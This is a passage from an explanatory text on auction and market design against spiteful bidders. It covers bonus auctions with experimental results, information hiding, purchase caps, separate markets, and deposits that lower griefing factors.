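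A seller that knows nothing about its bidders' spite has less to gain, and may even lose. Chen and Micali calculate the revenue that a second-price auction guarantees, assuming only that bidders avoid clearly bad bids. With nine bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 100, all with g = 0.5, the guarantee is 70, against 80 from selfish bidders. The guarantee can be as low as half the revenue from selfish bidders.

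The guarantee is lower because a spiteful bidder can gain by letting a rival overpay. Suppose a bidder values the item at 80 and expects a typical rival to value it at 50. If the bidder wins at 75, it makes 5. If the rival wins at 75, the rival loses 25, which is worth 12.5 to the spiteful bidder. The bidder therefore has a reason to stop bidding at 70. This matters only if rivals bid far above their own values, so the guarantee is very conservative. At the usual equilibrium for these bidders, the seller would earn 85.

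### Bonuses for honest bids

In *An Externality-Robust Auction*, Bartling and Netzer (2014) look for rules under which no bidder can change another's expected earnings. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, as in a first-price auction, but every bidder also receives a bonus that rises with its own bid.

For two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1, the bonus for a bid of b is b²/2. Suppose the rival bids honestly. A bidder with value v then wins with probability b and expects

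b(v − b) + b²/2 = vb − b²/2

This is highest at b = v, so honest bidding is the best reply. An honest winner pays exactly what the item is worth to it, so its only profit is the bonus. A spiteful rival that overbids to take the item therefore costs the honest bidder nothing, and cannot affect the bonus. Spite gives a bidder no reason to bid differently, however large its g. The same is true of generosity, and of owning shares in a competitor, which would otherwise lead a company to bid low to help that competitor.

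The seller expects the same revenue as in a second-price auction with selfish bidders, and the item still goes to whoever values it most. This doesn't contradict the theorem about threshold mechanisms, because honest bidding is the best reply only on average. Suppose a bidder with value 0.8 knew that its rival had bid 0.3. It would do best by bidding just above 0.3, which would earn it about 0.55 instead of the 0.32 from an honest bid.

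| Rule, with two bidders | Revenue | Total surplus | Free harm | Costly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 0.333 | 0.667 | Possible | Possible |
| The same with a minimum price of 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.583 | Possible | Possible |
| Offers at 0.625, then 0.5 | 0.391 | 0.539 | Stopped | Possible |
| One offer at 0.5 to one bidder | 0.250 | 0.375 | Stopped | Stopped |
| Bonus auction | 0.333 | 0.667 | Stopped | Stopped |

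The revenue and surplus figures are for selfish bidders. In theory the bonus auction is the best protection against spite, but the seller needs more information than in an ordinary auction because the right bonus depends on how bidders' values are distributed. If the seller misjudges that distribution, bidding honestly is no longer the best reply.

The seller can also lose money. Suppose 90% of bidders value the item at 1, 5% at 2 and 5% at 3. The seller must then pay large bonuses for high bids, because a bidder with a high value could otherwise bid low and still usually win. The bonus for a bid of 3 is 1.85. If both bidders bid 3, the seller collects 3 and pays out 3.70 in bonuses.

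The seller would also have to stop bidders from registering twice, since each registration earns a bonus. The auction does not deal with a bidder that cares about who gets the item rather than how much the rival earns in the auction, such as an incumbent trying to keep a competitor out of its market.

### How people bid when bonuses remove the opportunity

Bartling and Netzer tested the auction on 272 participants in Zurich, mostly students. Some played second-price auctions and others played bonus auctions, with 24 rounds each, random partners and values from 1 to 100. Other groups played the same auctions against a computer, so there was nobody to harm. In the second-price version, the computer repeated bids that people had made earlier.

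| Average bid minus value | Against a person | Against a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Bonus auction | −0.4 | 0.1 |

By this comparison, which Morgan and colleagues had suggested, about three fifths of the overbidding in second-price auctions depended on having a human rival. The remaining 1.9 points must have another cause. People who would spend money on a purely symbolic win bid more against the computer than others did, which suggests that some of them simply liked winning.

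The lack of overbidding in the bonus auction is probably not due to mistakes being more expensive there. Against an honest rival, bidding too high by a given amount costs a selfish bidder the same on average in both auctions. The average gap between bid and value was close to zero because bids above and below value cancelled out, not because everyone bid honestly. Individual bids varied more than in the second-price auction. This may be because the best bid in the bonus auction depends on what others do, while a second-price bidder who only wants to maximise its own profit never has to think about its rival.

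The item went to the bidder who valued it most in about 90% of cases under both rules. As in the theory, the seller bore the cost of the protection against spite. Average revenue was 34 in the bonus auction and 38 in the second-price auction, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.055).

A similar approach may help in two-sided trade. *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences* (Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues, 2014) studied trade between two parties who each have private information. Under the rule that would be best if people were selfish, a noticeable share of participants did not behave as intended. According to Bartling and Netzer, these systematic deviations disappeared under a rule that also prevents each side from influencing the other's payoff.

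### Hiding what makes harm safe

Sellers that want to keep an ordinary auction can make spiteful bidding riskier by limiting what bidders know about each other's bids. A bidder that wants to harm the winner without winning may win by accident if it has to guess the winning bid.

When spite is mild, bidders keep much more profit if their values are hidden from each other. In a second-price auction with two bidders, values uniform between 0 and 1, and g = 0.1, equilibrium revenue is 0.389 and the bidders' combined profit is 0.278 if each knows only its own value. If they know each other's values, Chen and Micali's analysis implies revenue of at least 0.636 and a combined profit of at most 0.030. Their analysis assumes that bidders rule out clearly bad bids, then rule out more because they expect their rivals to have done the same.

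Less sophisticated bidders might settle on a lower price, since many prices can be an equilibrium when values are known. This also helps to explain why Brandt and colleagues conclude the opposite, that revealing values lowers second-price revenue. Revealing values does lower revenue at g = 1, where only one price is possible. Hiding values therefore protects bidders best against weak spite, which seems to be the most common kind in people.

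When bids are hidden, a bidder with lexicographic spite can't be certain that a higher losing bid will cost it nothing. Hiding bids works less well against weighted spite, because a bidder with a high enough g will accept the risk of winning by accident. It also means that bidders learn less about what an item is worth to others. Clock auctions reveal demand to give bidders this information, so regulators who hide more of it lose part of the benefit of clock rounds.

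Information about who did what discourages spite. In the joy-of-destruction game, people did more harm when they could hide it. A seller might therefore keep bids secret during an auction and publish them with names afterwards, so that shareholders, regulators and rivals could see who had bid for packages they had no use for. In repeated auctions, though, bidders would learn from the published bids how far they could safely push each other next time, and cartel members could use them to check on one another.

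### Caps and separate markets

A limit on how much one company can buy prevents both bluffing and exclusion, whatever the motive. In the two-licence example, a limit of one licence each stops B from bidding for both, so B cannot raise A's bill. But the limit also removes all competition, so honest bidders, who would have paid 3 between them without it, pay nothing unless the seller sets a minimum price. The limit can also prevent an efficient outcome. If A valued one licence at 4 and both at 14, giving A both would create more value than a split, which would be worth 13.

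A cap protects companies from exclusion only if it is low enough. With three companies and a cap of one half, two of them can buy everything and leave the third with nothing, which operators said they had feared in Austria. A cap of 40% would have guaranteed each company the chance to buy at least 20%. In general, with n companies and a cap of s, each company has the chance to buy a share of at least 1 − (n − 1)s, so the cap has to be below 1/(n − 1) to prevent exclusion.

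When firms compete on quantity, capping the stronger firm's output protects a weak rival by stopping the stronger firm from flooding the market. In the earlier example, the firm with g = 1 drove out its higher-cost competitor by producing 0.50. If a regulator limits it to 0.40, the competitor covers its fixed cost and stays, and buyers pay 0.40 instead of the monopoly price of 0.50. But the sum of buyers' surplus and profits is 0.35, slightly less than the 0.375 under monopoly, because a less efficient firm remains in business. If the competitor would have survived without the cap, the cap only keeps prices up.

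Aradhye and colleagues point out that if each bidder has its own items and prices, no bidder's choice can affect another. Separating markets this way stops every kind of spite, including the kind that accepts a loss, for any number of items. But an item reserved for one bidder cannot go to another that values it more. Separation therefore wastes little value when all bidders need roughly the same thing, such as a minimum amount of spectrum, and much more when the seller doesn't know who should get what.

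### Deposits

Where harm is visible afterward, the simplest remedy is to have participants pay a deposit in advance and forfeit it if they cause harm. If rivals lose L and the harmer already gives up c, a deposit of d lowers the griefing factor from L/c to L/(c + d).

In the minimal example, A gives up 1 point to make B lose 5. A deposit of 1.5 lowers the factor from 5 to 2, which deters anyone with a g below 0.5. Deterring everyone with a g below 1 takes a deposit of 4. If B receives the deposit, 2 is enough, because A then loses 3 and B's loss also falls to 3, which lowers the factor to 1. However, B then gains from a false accusation.

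Lexicographic spite is the easiest to deter, since any deposit puts a cost on harm that was free. For the same reason, a small fee on every bid in a second-price auction would stop losers from raising their bids for free. With two bidders, a fee of 1% of the bid would make selfish bidders bid 0.01 below their values, while a bidder with g = 1 would lower its bid by only about half a cent. Honest losers would also pay the fee, so the auction would be neither exactly incentive compatible nor individually rational.

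The size of the deposit needed also depends on the attacker's motive, since a penalty that stops a profit-seeking attacker, as on the Lightning Network, may not stop a spiteful one. Large deposits tie up money, which is harder for small companies than for large ones, so a deposit meant to protect competitors can keep the smaller ones out of the market.

Deposits also fail when nobody can tell who caused the harm. When a message goes missing in a proof-of-stake network, for example, the network may have to fine both the sender and the receiver. If it fines the sender x and the receiver y, the griefing factor is y/x for a malicious sender and x/y for a malicious receiver. Their product is always 1, so no choice of fines can push both below 1. Equal fines deter agents that value their own money more than their rival's loss, but not agents that value the rival's loss more (g above 1).
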